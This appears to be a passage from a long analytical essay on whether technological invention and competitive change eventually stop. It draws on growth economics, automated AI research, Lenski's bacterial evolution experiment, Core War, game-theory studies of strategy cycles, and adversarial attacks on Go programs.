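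Bostrom argues that research priorities affect when people gain a capability, but not whether they do. As instruments and general understanding improve, a neglected technology gets easier to develop, until even a tiny effort is enough. If each step is feasible, a long series of difficult steps only causes delay. The conjecture would be false if physics allowed some important technology that no amount of work could produce. An example might be a hugely complex machine that fails if any part is wrong, and whose parts nobody can test separately. The conjecture would also be false if research continued forever but never happened to reach some important technology.

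MacAskill uses a similar idea in the Forethought essay on lock-in. He defines technological maturity as the hypothetical point when society has invented all major technologies. He expects change to slow down before then, because fewer innovations would be left to explore.

Both definitions leave room for small improvements. A civilisation that can travel between stars has that capability even if a better design would make its ships 1% lighter. Bostrom's conjecture also assumes that development continues, but technology could stop changing long before it was complete. In the earlier search example, an agent should stop searching once the expected gain falls below the cost. If all competitors reached that point, they would stop inventing while useful inventions still remained. A dominant actor could stop them from inventing even sooner.

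### What compound growth implies

In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson argues that both economic growth and useful innovation must end fairly soon on a timescale of billions of years. Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years* reproduces the passage.

His argument rests on compound growth. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, notes that income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. If world output grew at that rate for 10,000 years, it would increase by a factor of

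1.02^10,000 ≈ 10⁸⁶.

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support about a million economies the size of today's world economy. Slower growth only delays the problem. The last column of the table shows how long output would take to reach one present-day world economy per atom in our galaxy, which has about 10⁷⁰ atoms.

| Growth per year | Increase over 10,000 years | Time to reach one world economy per atom in the galaxy |
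|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22,000-fold | 161,000 years |
| 0.7% | 10³⁰-fold | 23,000 years |
| 2% | 10⁸⁶-fold | 8,100 years |
| 4.7% | 10²⁰⁰-fold | 3,500 years |

The last row is Hanson's own example, an economy that doubles every 15 years. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes it.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson says that a million more years at the growth rates of the last century would multiply output by 10³⁰⁰⁰. That factor requires growth of about 0.7% a year, much less than the last century's. It seems to come from an earlier post, quoted in *Absolute limits* (2011), in which Hanson supposed that income doubled once a century. Bostrom reports that world output rose by about 3,700% during the twentieth century, which over a million years would give a factor of about 10¹⁵⁸⁰⁰. The mismatch doesn't weaken Hanson's argument, because the growth rates he cites imply a far larger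 factor than the one he gives.

A more serious objection is that output measures value, which need not depend on the amount of matter. Econlib's *Robins atoms* (2009) imagines a universe containing one person and one excellent virtual reality machine, inside which that person is a god. In the comments on *This Can't Go On*, an essay that repeats the argument about atoms, one reader accepts that several world economies per atom sounds absurd, but points out that this doesn't prove it is physically impossible. Hanson replies that virtual worlds could become more detailed without limit, but creatures like us would gain less and less from the extra detail. This reply is plausible for humans but weaker for minds that could redesign what they enjoy.

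Even if the argument about atoms succeeds, it only shows that output can't keep growing at a steady percentage. A country whose total output never rises can still replace sailing ships with steamships, so inventions could keep upsetting competition after growth ends.

### Matter, efficiency and ideas

People who discuss limits often don't distinguish between the supply of matter and energy, the efficiency of devices, and the stock of useful ideas. A civilisation could reach any one of these limits long before the others.

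Settling space adds matter and energy, but not fast enough to sustain compound growth. *Staving off cosmic Malthus* (2009) credits this point to the researcher Anders Sandberg. If a civilisation expands in all directions at nearly the speed of light, the volume it controls grows with the cube of time, so its annual growth rate is 3 divided by the number of years since it set out. After a century, the rate is 3% a year. It falls to 0.03% after 10,000 years and 0.0003% after a million.

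The physicist Rolf Landauer discovered that erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which limits how efficient computers can become. At room temperature, one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that a simple arithmetic operation takes about 10 erasures, which allows 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips at the time performed about 10¹³, so their efficiency could still improve about three-million-fold. The limit doesn't apply to reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, and it is less strict at lower temperatures.

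A fixed stock of atoms allows a vast number of arrangements, and a computer at Landauer's bound can still run a better program, so neither of these limits shows how many useful ideas there are. Hanson accepts that an effectively infinite space of designs would remain to be searched, but he argues that the search would find useful improvements astronomically more slowly. His case therefore depends mostly on how hard it gets to find the next good idea.

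### Why ideas get harder to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured this difficulty in various industries, products and firms. They split growth into two parts:

growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity.

If growth stays steady while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be contributing less. A well-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Keeping that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The writer Jason Crawford explains some of the reasons in *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"*. Early chipmakers could make progress by mechanising manual work, while their successors have to deal with the random behaviour of individual atoms and with electrons that leak through barriers.

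"Harder to find" here refers to percentage gains. Over the 43 years of data that Crawford describes, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, growing about three-million-fold. The average researcher at the end was therefore adding about 160,000 times as many transistors to a chip each year as the average researcher at the start. But percentages are usually the better measure in a competition, because a million extra transistors would have made a chip unbeatable in 1971 and would be unremarkable now.

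The same pattern holds for technology as a whole. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate that the world's effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate.

Suppose, then, that every 90 years' worth of progress makes further progress 20 times harder. If research effort stopped growing today, the next 1,000 years would bring roughly as much progress as a century does now. The 9,000 years after that would add only about 70 years' worth. Total progress would rise with the logarithm of time. Discovery would therefore never stop, but it would soon be too slow for most competitors to notice. In the bandit problem's terms, the total change V would keep growing while V/T fell towards zero.

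Research effort may well stop growing if people have to do the research. Jones argues that long-run growth in living standards depends on growth in the number of people looking for ideas. He estimates that population growth has supplied only about 0.3 of the 2 percentage points of annual American growth since the 1950s. Much of the rest came from longer schooling and from devoting a larger share of the economy to research, and neither can increase forever. In his model, growth fades away if the world's population levels off or declines.

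### Old ideas as ingredients for new ones

If inventors make new ideas by combining old ones, every discovery gives them another idea to combine. Martin Weitzman (1998) modelled this process, using Thomas Edison's search for a light-bulb filament as his example. Edison tried thousands of materials with the rest of his apparatus until one worked, and the light bulb then became a component of headlights and desk lamps.

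*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on this kind of model, gives an example that starts with 100 ideas, which can form 4,950 pairs. If 1% of the pairs are useful, testing them all yields 49 new ideas. The 149 ideas then form 6,076 pairs that nobody has tried, which yield 61 more. Growth looks slow for several rounds and then explodes, with 1.6 million untested pairs in the fifth round and 153 million in the sixth.

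Once there are more untested combinations than the economy can afford to test, only the resources available for research determine how fast technology advances. If each test cost $1 million, the whole American economy of 2020, worth $21 trillion, could pay for 21 million tests a year. Growth can continue at a steady percentage rate if the useful share of pairs stays at 1% and each invention funds a fixed number of further tests. If combinations get harder to make, growth can stop. Weitzman's model therefore makes it unlikely that untested combinations will run out, but it doesn't guarantee that useful ones will remain.

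In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023), Jones instead treated each combination as a recipe with its own productivity. A new recipe matters only if it beats the best one so far. Jones assumed that productivities come from a thin-tailed distribution, such as a bell curve, in which very high values are extremely rare. With a bell curve that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, finding a recipe that beats 0 takes two tries on average. Beating 1 takes about six, and beating 5 takes more than three million.

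Progress can still be steady because the number of recipes grows faster than the difficulty of finding better ones. With n ingredients, each of which a recipe can include or leave out, there are 2ⁿ recipes. The best of N draws from a bell curve is roughly √(2 ln N), so the productivity of the best of 2ⁿ recipes is about 1.18 × √n. Doubling that productivity therefore takes four times as many ingredients. If the number of ingredients grows 4% a year, the productivity of the best recipe grows about 2% a year.

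This works only if someone can find the best of the 2ⁿ recipes that n ingredients allow. With 266 ingredients, there are about as many recipes as atoms in the observable universe. If inventors had to try recipes one by one, and the number they tried grew by a steady percentage, the best productivity would rise only with the square root of time. Jones avoids this problem by assuming that inventors can sort through the possibilities without using any resources, and need resources only to develop the promising ones. The essay compares this to Henri Poincaré's description of his mathematical work, in which useless combinations never came to mind.

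Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018) assumed instead that researchers get worse at sorting as the number of possibilities grows. Progress then slows but never stops. They doubt AI could prevent this in the long run, since enough ingredients would overwhelm any system, however good.

These models show how supply and difficulty interact, but they can't be used to determine whether technology runs out, because that depends on the distribution's upper tail. A better recipe always exists if productivity follows a bell curve, but growth must eventually end if productivity has a maximum, however many recipes there are. Existing inventions come from the part of the distribution that people have already searched, and would look much the same in either case. Mahadevan and Fisher's tiny invasion probabilities depended on the same choice of distribution.

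### When researchers can be copied

AI could remove the link between research and human population. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that effective compute, which combines the amount of computing hardware with the efficiency of software, grows about tenfold a year. After a decade at that rate, computers could run ten billion copies of an AI system for every one they can run today. The increase would be smaller if the most useful systems each needed much more computing power.

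*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) shows that a fixed population of automated researchers, however large, can't sustain exponential growth, just as a fixed human population can't. Efficiency gains help because the same hardware can then run more automated researchers, which has the same effect as population growth. Capability gains help by reducing the share of research tasks that only humans can do.

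That share can hold back everything else. Let α be the share of tasks that AI can do, L the amount of human research labour, and σ a measure, below 1, of how easily one task can replace another. Even with unlimited computing power, research capacity can't exceed

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)).

If σ is 0.5, automating 90% of tasks allows at most a 100-fold increase over human labour alone, and automating 99% at most a 10,000-fold increase. For research to keep accelerating, progress has to both increase the supply of automated labour and shrink the share of tasks left to humans quickly enough.

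More copies alone also don't overcome a thin tail. On the bell curve above, beating a productivity of about 8.4 takes ten billion times as many tries as beating 5. Copies would achieve much more if they could predict which combinations were worth trying.

Progress could still be very fast for a while. Fitting a century of progress into a decade takes far more than ten times today's research effort, because ideas get harder to find. If research gets 20 times harder with every 90 years' worth of progress, effort over the decade has to average about 80 times today's level. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect physical experiments and equipment shortages to slow progress, but probably not enough to prevent a century's worth in less than a decade.

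Forethought's research note on physical limits gives a rough idea of how far the increase in effort could go. It estimates that effective compute could grow by a factor of about 10¹² from better software, 10⁶ from better chips, and 10¹⁴ from making more chips and powering them with all of the Sun's output. These factors multiply to about 10³², a limit that effective compute would reach in 32 years if it grew tenfold a year.

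If research effort rose in proportion to effective compute, and ideas kept getting harder to find at the twentieth century's rate, a 10³²-fold increase in both would produce about 2,200 years' worth of progress at today's pace. After that, research effort within the solar system could no longer grow, and progress would slow to the logarithmic rate described above. At 2% growth a year, 2,200 years' worth of progress would multiply output by about 10¹⁹, so research could slow drastically long before output came close to one world economy per atom.

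This calculation extrapolates from 90 years of data to a far longer period, and the software estimate depends on guesses about how efficiently a brain learns. Forethought presents the note as rough work. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to turn accelerating growth into an S-shaped curve, but say nobody knows where it will bend.

Estimates of how hard particular inventions would be could narrow this uncertainty. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) says almost nobody makes them. It recommends precisely defining a technology, such as a self-replicating interstellar probe, stating how many AI workers are available and what they can do, and then estimating how long they would need. Similar work succeeded in 1903, when Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space, 41 years before a rocket got there. Such studies can show that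 important technologies remain to be built, but not that a list of possible technologies is complete.

### New tools and new fields

The physicist David Deutsch made the strongest case for the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argued that every solution reveals new problems, so explanatory knowledge has no end. He also argued that people can achieve anything the laws of physics allow if they have the right knowledge, which is close to Bostrom's conjecture. Deutsch and Bostrom differ on what comes afterwards, but Bostrom's conjecture concerns basic capabilities, and a civilisation might gain all the important ones while its explanations kept improving.

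The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2017), in *The Past and the Future of Innovation*, describes how better tools let people observe things their senses can't detect, and so create subjects nobody could have studied before. The telescope, microscope and barometer made much of the seventeenth century's scientific revolution possible. X-ray crystallography revealed the structure of DNA and contributed to 29 other projects that won Nobel prizes. Inventions also drew scientists' attention to questions they had neglected. Sadi Carnot began the study of thermodynamics after watching a steam engine at work.

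Mokyr's example of water power shows how misleading a slowdown can be. People in the West invented it in the first century BC and improved it only slowly for almost two thousand years. Someone in 1700 could reasonably have concluded that little was left to discover. Progress then accelerated suddenly when engineers began using better experiments and mathematics. Mokyr thinks that tinkering alone, without science, would eventually have run into diminishing returns.

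Crawford makes a similar argument about whole fields. A single field can run out of ideas, but people have kept finding new fields, such as computing in the twentieth century and mRNA technology in the twenty-first. He points out that ideas have been getting harder to find since the Stone Age, yet growth has accelerated over most of history because the number of researchers and the quality of their tools have also increased. His argument depends on that increase continuing, and he accepts that a constant research effort can't sustain exponential growth.

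Crawford's history is good evidence against the claim that invention is nearly over, but much weaker evidence about the next million years. New fields may get harder to find, and each new instrument leaves one fewer way for a better instrument to surprise us. *Absolute limits* also quotes Hanson's argument that known physics is complete enough for most practical purposes, so new physics would matter only in very unusual cases. But known physics still allows an enormous number of possible machines. People knew the laws that govern a transistor's electrons for about two decades before anyone built a transistor.

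### Ideas that don't change who wins

Even an endless supply of useful ideas might not keep a competition changing. Suppose a machine has reached half of its maximum efficiency, and each new invention closes half of the remaining gap. There is always another invention to make. The first gives its owner a 50% advantage over a rival using the previous design, but the tenth gives only about 0.05%. All future inventions together can't quite double the machine's efficiency, so V levels off.

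A small advantage can still decide a contest if it lasts long enough, and selection might not finish eliminating weaker competitors until invention had almost stopped. But a competitor considering a search has to compare the advantage with the resources the search would use. If every search used 1% of a firm's resources, a 0.05% gain would have to last a long time to make the search worthwhile.

Imitation can also remove the advantage an invention gives. Jones stresses that any number of people can use the same idea at once. An invention that every rival copies immediately may make them all richer without changing which of them wins.

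Ideas aimed at rivals are different because physical efficiency doesn't limit their value. A new code, bluff or ambush succeeds because the opponent hasn't prepared for it. Bostrom observes that a closed system with a finite number of possible states must eventually stop or repeat itself, which seems to imply that rivals will run out of surprises, but this could take an extremely long time. A plan of 300 yes-or-no choices has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ versions, far more than anyone could try before the stars burned out.

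Most of those versions would be useless, and many of the others would resemble plans the opponent already knew how to counter. Technology keeps a competition changing only if new ideas keep giving someone an advantage large enough to matter, and the number of possible ideas is weak evidence of whether they will.

### Mathematics in 2026 as a test

The AI results in mathematics in 2026 help test whether faster research exhausts a field or enlarges it. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can produce infinite speeds in finite time under an outside force. Another system produced a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the speed of quantum computers. AI also produced hundreds of manuscripts in a single batch, many of which a computer can check, as well as candidate refutations of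 the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain calculations must take.

Some of these results remove questions without obviously adding any. The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem, for example, rules out a possible line of invention by showing that quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer readings of the data than ordinary computers need.

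A refutation of the exponential time hypothesis would have the opposite effect. According to the hypothesis, the time needed to solve a basic kind of logic puzzle grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle in the worst case. Computer scientists have used it to argue that many other problems can't be solved quickly. If one of the refutations holds, those arguments fail, and people will have reason to look again for faster ways to solve all of those problems.

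Whether a field runs out of worthwhile questions depends on m, the average number of new ones each answer raises. If m is below 1, a field that starts with Q open questions will produce Q/(1 − m) answers in total before it runs out. With m = 0.9, 1,000 questions lead to 10,000 answers. If m is above 1, new questions arise faster than people answer them. Faster research makes a field with m below 1 run out sooner, but doesn't by itself change m.

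The 2026 results mostly show an increase in speed. We would expect a wave of solutions to old problems in both cases, because mathematicians had built up a long backlog before AI could help with it. Measuring m would require counting the new questions and judging how much each one matters, since an AI system could produce endless unimportant variations on a solved problem.

The results are better evidence about what a long delay means. Experts had failed for many years to solve several of these problems, yet AI systems solved them within months. As with water power, progress had been slow because of the methods available and the number of people searching, not because the ideas had run out. A slowdown in another field is therefore weak evidence that the field is nearly finished.

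Mathematics may also be a poor guide to technology. A computer can check a proof easily, whereas a new engine or drug needs physical tests that more thinking can't always replace. And mathematics can't run out of questions. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of basic rules that covers arithmetic and that a machine could list can neither prove nor disprove some statements about numbers. Settling most such statements would give no firm or army an advantage. A practical and much faster way of solving logic puzzles might give them one, because scheduling deliveries and designing chips involve closely related problems.

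## What long-running experiments and games show

Researchers have watched bacteria, computer programs and game players compete for a long time while outside conditions stayed the same. If rivals keep changing the environment for each other, newcomers should go on succeeding at a steady rate. If competition reaches an equilibrium, or useful improvements run out, newcomers should succeed less and less often. These cases can't test the remaining view, that one dominant actor ends the competition, because no competitor in them has the power to keep all new ones out.

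### Bacteria in an unchanging flask

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from one ancestral strain. Each day, researchers move 1% of every population into fresh liquid with a little glucose. The bacteria multiply about a hundredfold, which takes 6.6 generations, and then run out of food. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze a sample. The frozen bacteria stay alive, so the researchers can grow ancestors and descendants in the same flask and measure fitness as the ratio of their growth rates.

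In 2013, Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to the fitness measurements from the first 50,000 generations. One was a hyperbola, which rises towards a ceiling. The other was a power law, which slows down but has no ceiling. If t is the number of generations and the ancestor's fitness is 1, the best fits were:

- hyperbola: fitness = 1 + 0.7007 × t / (t + 4,431)
- power law: fitness = (1 + 0.00515 × t)^0.095

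In the hyperbola, fitness can't exceed about 1.70, because the fraction t / (t + 4,431) approaches 1 as time passes. Under the power law, each tenfold increase in time eventually multiplies fitness by 10^0.095, or about 1.24, so the bacteria can always gain another 24%, but each gain takes ten times as long as the one before.

| Generations | Time at the experiment's pace | Fitness on the hyperbola | Fitness on the power law |
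|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2 years | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 60,000 | 25 years | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 600,000 | 250 years | 1.70 | 2.15 |
| 6 million | 2,500 years | 1.70 | 2.67 |

The power law and the hyperbola are almost identical early on, so distinguishing them requires a long experiment. When Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski fitted both curves to the first 20,000 generations alone, the power law predicted the later measurements accurately, while the hyperbola predicted too little improvement.

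Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, tested the power law and the hyperbola on another 10,000 generations. They ran more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the populations, since the other three no longer suited the standard test. Each population competed against a strain from generation 40,000, because small differences are easier to measure between closely matched competitors. All nine populations were still improving. Their average fitness rose by 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000, whereas the power law had predicted 3.9% and the hyperbola 1.3%.

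This is strong evidence against a ceiling at 1.7, but not against a higher one. Under the power law, fitness takes about 8,500 years to reach 3, so a ceiling there would have had little visible effect so far. According to *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014), a slowing curve alone also does little to distinguish between explanations for the slowdown, including those in which mutations don't affect one another's benefits.

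The way researchers measure fitness could also mislead them. In *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, Fink and Manhart (2026) compared fitness per generation, which Lenski's group uses, with fitness per daily cycle. In a simulation, fitness per generation kept rising after fitness per cycle had levelled off. But when they reanalysed the data from Lenski's bacteria, both measures showed the same long-term trend. The two measures still ranked the twelve populations differently at almost every time point.

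The bacteria are therefore close to stasis in fitness. Stasis here includes evolution that slows without limit, where the total change V keeps growing but the change per generation falls towards zero. The bacteria look less static genetically. Good, McDonald and colleagues (2017), in *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations*, sequenced DNA from all twelve populations at 500-generation intervals. They found several beneficial mutations competing for dominance in each population throughout the experiment. Mahadevan and Fisher note that mutations kept succeeding at an undiminished rate long after the fitness gains had slowed.

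Both findings can be true because the fitness curve measures each population against an ancestor that vanished from the flasks long ago. A mutation spreads if it helps against the bacteria now in the flask. If those bacteria keep changing, new mutations can keep spreading while adding very little to performance against the ancestor.

### How the bacteria made new niches

Lenski's bacteria grow in well-shaken flasks with glucose as the only sugar, which leaves them few ways to specialise, but most of the populations specialised anyway. In the best-studied case, one lineage grows quickly on glucose and releases acetate as waste. A second grows more slowly on glucose but lives on the acetate, and survives better once the glucose runs out. Each does better when it is rare, so neither eliminates the other. *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community* reports that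 nine of the twelve populations evolved two lineages that coexisted for tens of thousands of generations, and that both lineages kept adapting.

Another population evolved the ability to eat citrate, which the researchers had added to the liquid for chemical reasons, not as food. Citrate had been in all the flasks from the first day, but this population took more than 30,000 generations to use it, and none of the other eleven has. As with water power, the long wait before this change didn't mean that nothing was left to find.

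Even tiny genetic differences can change how rivals affect one another. In *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025) built strains carrying one or two of five mutations that had succeeded early in Lenski's experiment. They then had the strains compete in pairs, with one strain starting at about 1%, 20%, 80% or 99% of the population. In about 80% of the pairs, a strain's advantage depended on how common it was, and that advantage usually shrank as the strain spread.

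Part of the explanation is that a faster strain gains on its rival only while glucose remains, and the glucose runs out sooner when the faster strain is common. If a strain grows 10% faster than its rival, this effect alone makes its daily advantage about 9% smaller when it dominates than when it is rare. The effect can't reverse an advantage, but the advantage did reverse in two of the pairs, so the strains must also have affected each other in other ways.

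Niches can fill up, too. *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* reports that the glucose and acetate specialists coexisted for more than 14,000 generations without any third strain replacing them. In *Rediversification Following Ecotype Isolation Reveals Hidden Adaptive Potential*, researchers opened a niche by removing the glucose specialist. The acetate specialist, grown on its own, gave rise to a new type that did well when rare, but this type generally couldn't get established once the glucose specialist was returned.

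Coexistence can also end. *Adaptation, Clonal Interference, and Frequency-Dependent Interactions in a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (Maddamsetti, Lenski and Barrick, 2015) describes two lineages in another population that coexisted for more than 6,000 generations before one accumulated enough beneficial mutations to drive the other extinct.

The experiment is stronger evidence for continued change than for ever-growing variety, because the usual result was two lasting lineages rather than three or more.

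### Programs that fight and parasites that guess

Core War is a 1984 programming game in which programs called warriors fight inside a shared computer memory, typically a ring of 8,000 cells. Instructions and data share cells, so a warrior can overwrite a rival's code. Some warriors copy themselves widely, some scan the memory for rivals, and some scatter instructions that crash any program that runs them. The last warrior still running wins.

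Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used a language model to evolve warriors, which are programs that fight each other. They started with a human-written warrior and had the model repeatedly modify programs, keeping those that fought best against that warrior. They added the winner to the list of opponents, and in the next round looked for a warrior that could beat the whole list. They did this from 96 different starting warriors and tested the winners against 317 human-written warriors not used in training.

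Training against one fixed opponent produced narrow specialists. In a separate experiment with 294 human-written targets, the evolved specialists collectively beat or drew with 96% of the targets, but the average specialist did so against only 28%. Training against a growing list of opponents produced generalists. Over the rounds, the winners did better against unfamiliar opponents, and winners from separate runs began to get similar results against the same opponents. Their code, however, still varied as much between runs as it had at the start. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the eyes of insects and mammals, which evolved separately to do the same job.

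The convergence was weak and appeared only in averages over many runs. It followed a logarithmic curve, so if the first step towards a common behaviour takes from round 1 to round 2, the tenth step of the same size takes from round 512 to round 1,024.

Some of the slowdown within each run follows from the design. In the tenth round the newest warrior is only one of ten opponents, so its arrival changes the task much less than the second opponent's did. Old warriors also stay on the list and never adapt. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge the first point and consider the convergence between separate runs more surprising, because the design doesn't explain it.

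In the same study, making each new warrior face ten past winners instead of one reduced rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77%. A warrior that only has to beat the latest winner can use a strategy that would have lost to an earlier winner. Competition is therefore more likely to settle if old strategies remain in use, or if rivals can bring them back.

The variety in the code matters less than it may seem. Kumar and colleagues measured it by comparing the programs' text, which can differ in ways that don't affect a fight. A rival's payoffs depend on what a warrior does, so if behaviour had fully converged, the environment would have stopped changing for the competitors even if every programmer wrote different code.

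A simulation of parasites gives stronger support to the view that rivals keep each other evolving. *How Turing parasites expand the computational landscape of digital life* (Seoane and Solé, 2019) models hosts that survive by predicting strings of random bits. Each guess uses resources, and each correct guess earns some. Parasites take a share of a host's earnings by predicting the host. An organism's complexity is the number of bits in its internal model, and its offspring's model can be one bit larger or smaller.

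Parasites take more from simple hosts because they are easy to predict, and simple parasites starve because they predict complex hosts badly. In many runs, both sides therefore became steadily more complex, with no sign of slowing down. In others, long quiet periods interrupted the rise, or complexity collapsed and left complex hosts living with simple parasites for hundreds of generations before the race resumed.

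Seoane and Solé stopped a simulation once the hosts' complexity exceeded the length of the string they were predicting, which was 50 bits in their main examples, so their finding of no slowdown covers only a short range of complexity. Their organisms can also always add another bit, so complexity has no upper limit, and earlier models had shown that unbounded traits can escalate for ever. Their more informative result is that stasis lasting hundreds of generations can end without any change in outside conditions.

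### Cycles of strategies in games

A game can have some strategies that are simply better than others and some that beat one another in cycles, as rock, paper and scissors do. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that most games people enjoy combine the two in the shape of a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how many strategies form cycles. The top is widest at middling skill and narrows towards both the best and the worst play. Improving players would first meet many styles that counter one another, and later only a few.

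Czarnecki and colleagues proved that the cycles can be enormous. In a long game, players can use their early moves to signal to each other which strategy they are following, while both can still win. They can then win or lose on purpose according to a table agreed in advance, which can contain any pattern of wins, including a cycle. Go allows at least 1,000 bits of such signalling, so it has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. No sensible player would use these strategies, and the proof doesn't show that the cycles disappear among strong players.

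The evidence for a narrow top comes from experiments on nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Go on a tiny board and StarCraft II. For most of them, Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 artificial players by running standard search programs with different strengths and different random choices. Some of these players tried to lose. For StarCraft II, they used players from the training of the AI system AlphaStar.

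"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" measured width by finding a mixture of strategies that no other strategy could beat on average, grouping the strategies in that mixture, removing them, and repeating the process on the rest. A large group means that many strategies at that level counter one another. In all nine games, the groups were large at middling skill and small near the top, although tiny-board Go still needed more than one style among the best players.

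They also ran a simple form of training in which a new player had to beat the current group on average to replace its oldest member. Small groups cycled through strategies without progressing, but groups above a critical size reached the best strategies in almost every game. Learners therefore need many different opponents while they are mediocre, and fewer as they approach perfect play.

Colonel Blotto, a game invented for theory, has the opposite shape, with groups of strategies that grew larger towards the top. Each player divides a fixed number of soldiers among several battlefields and wins those where they have more. With six soldiers and three battlefields, 2–2–2 loses to 3–3–0, which loses to 4–0–2, which loses to 0–3–3, so a good player has to be unpredictable. Fixed rules therefore don't guarantee that the number of useful strategies will shrink. Czarnecki and colleagues treat Blotto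 as a poor model of games that people enjoy, but armies, political campaigns and firms with advertising budgets all have to divide limited resources without knowing how their rivals will divide theirs.

Later work has found the spinning-top shape among human players, whose styles might have been different from those of search programs. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) analysed more than a billion online games in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*. Cycles were most common at ratings of roughly 1300 to 1700, where most players were, and became rarer above and below that range. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same shape in human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Both studies grouped players by rating, which can hide how individual styles match up.

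Research on Go suggests that even a very strong player can remain vulnerable to unusual strategies. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program that researchers trained specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attack exploits KataGo's poor judgement of stones connected in a ring, and it worked even when KataGo examined ten million possibilities per move. One of the researchers learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

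Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. They trained programs on hand-made examples of the attack, trained them against a series of new attackers, and changed the network's design. Some defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the old one.

These results show that a program can be far better than any human and still be far from perfect. They don't refute the spinning-top account, which concerns play close to perfection. A rating is an average over familiar opponents, so it can be high even when a program has a weakness that none of them has looked for. The attackers gained a great deal from exploration in a game whose rules have barely changed for centuries, although they mostly kept finding the same weakness.

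### Games with little left to discover

Top correspondence chess is much closer to exhaustion. Players have days to choose each move, and the international federation lets them use chess engines. In recent world championship finals, roughly 90% or more of games have been draws.

Opening research helps correspondence players less than it once did. In an ordinary tournament, an opponent who faces a surprising move has to solve a hard problem within minutes and without help. A correspondence opponent can analyse the same move for days with an engine and will usually find an adequate reply. Much of the move's value in a tournament comes from the opponent's lack of time, so it is less useful in correspondence play even though it may be equally good.

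A small chance of winning can be worth a lot when everyone else draws. Suppose a player never loses and has a 1% chance of winning each of 16 games. The chance of at least one win is about 15%. If research raises the chance per game to 2%, that rises to about 28%. The player's average tournament score rises by only 0.08 points, but a single win could decide the tournament. Exploration can therefore stay worthwhile for players who care about rank, even when it barely affects their average score.

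Frequent draws in correspondence chess don't prove that perfect play leads to a draw. Chess has around 10^44 legal positions, far too many for anyone to check. Players also rely on similar engines, so they may all miss the same winning plans, as the strongest Go programs missed the same weakness.

Checkers has been exhausted in the sense that the result of perfect play is known. In 2007, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues finished a project begun in 1989 by proving that neither side can force a win from the starting position. The game has about 5 × 10^20 positions, but they didn't have to examine them all. They worked out the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion, and then searched forward from the start until they had enough lines of play to settle the result.

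Opening research in checkers cannot get more than a draw against a player who follows the 2007 proof, but it can still win games against people, who can't memorise it. Long before the proof, organisers of serious checkers tournaments dealt with repeated draws by choosing the first three moves by lot. Organisers of chess engine tournaments similarly make the programs start from unbalanced positions. In both games, exploration became more useful again because somebody outside the contest changed the starting conditions.

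### Fixed rules and new niches

A chess player can find a better plan but can't add a piece to the board or invent another way to score. Each discovery leaves fewer to make, which is a large part of why such games tend to narrow. In Lenski's experiment with bacteria, by contrast, one successful lineage released acetate, which became a new source of food for another.

This difference isn't enough to predict every case. Blotto has fixed rules and rewards more variety at higher levels of play. One new lineage entered the acetate niche, after which it was hard for a third to enter. Whether change stops can also depend on what is measured. In both the flasks and Core War, progress by one measure slowed roughly with the logarithm of time, while the genes in the flasks kept changing and the code in Core War stayed varied.

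An economy of powerful agents would resemble the flasks of bacteria in that one firm's product or waste can become another's raw material. Smartphones, for instance, created a market for apps. The agents could go further than bacteria by trading, merging and rewriting the rules of their competition. Czarnecki's games and Core War include none of this, and in most of them one side can gain only what the other loses.

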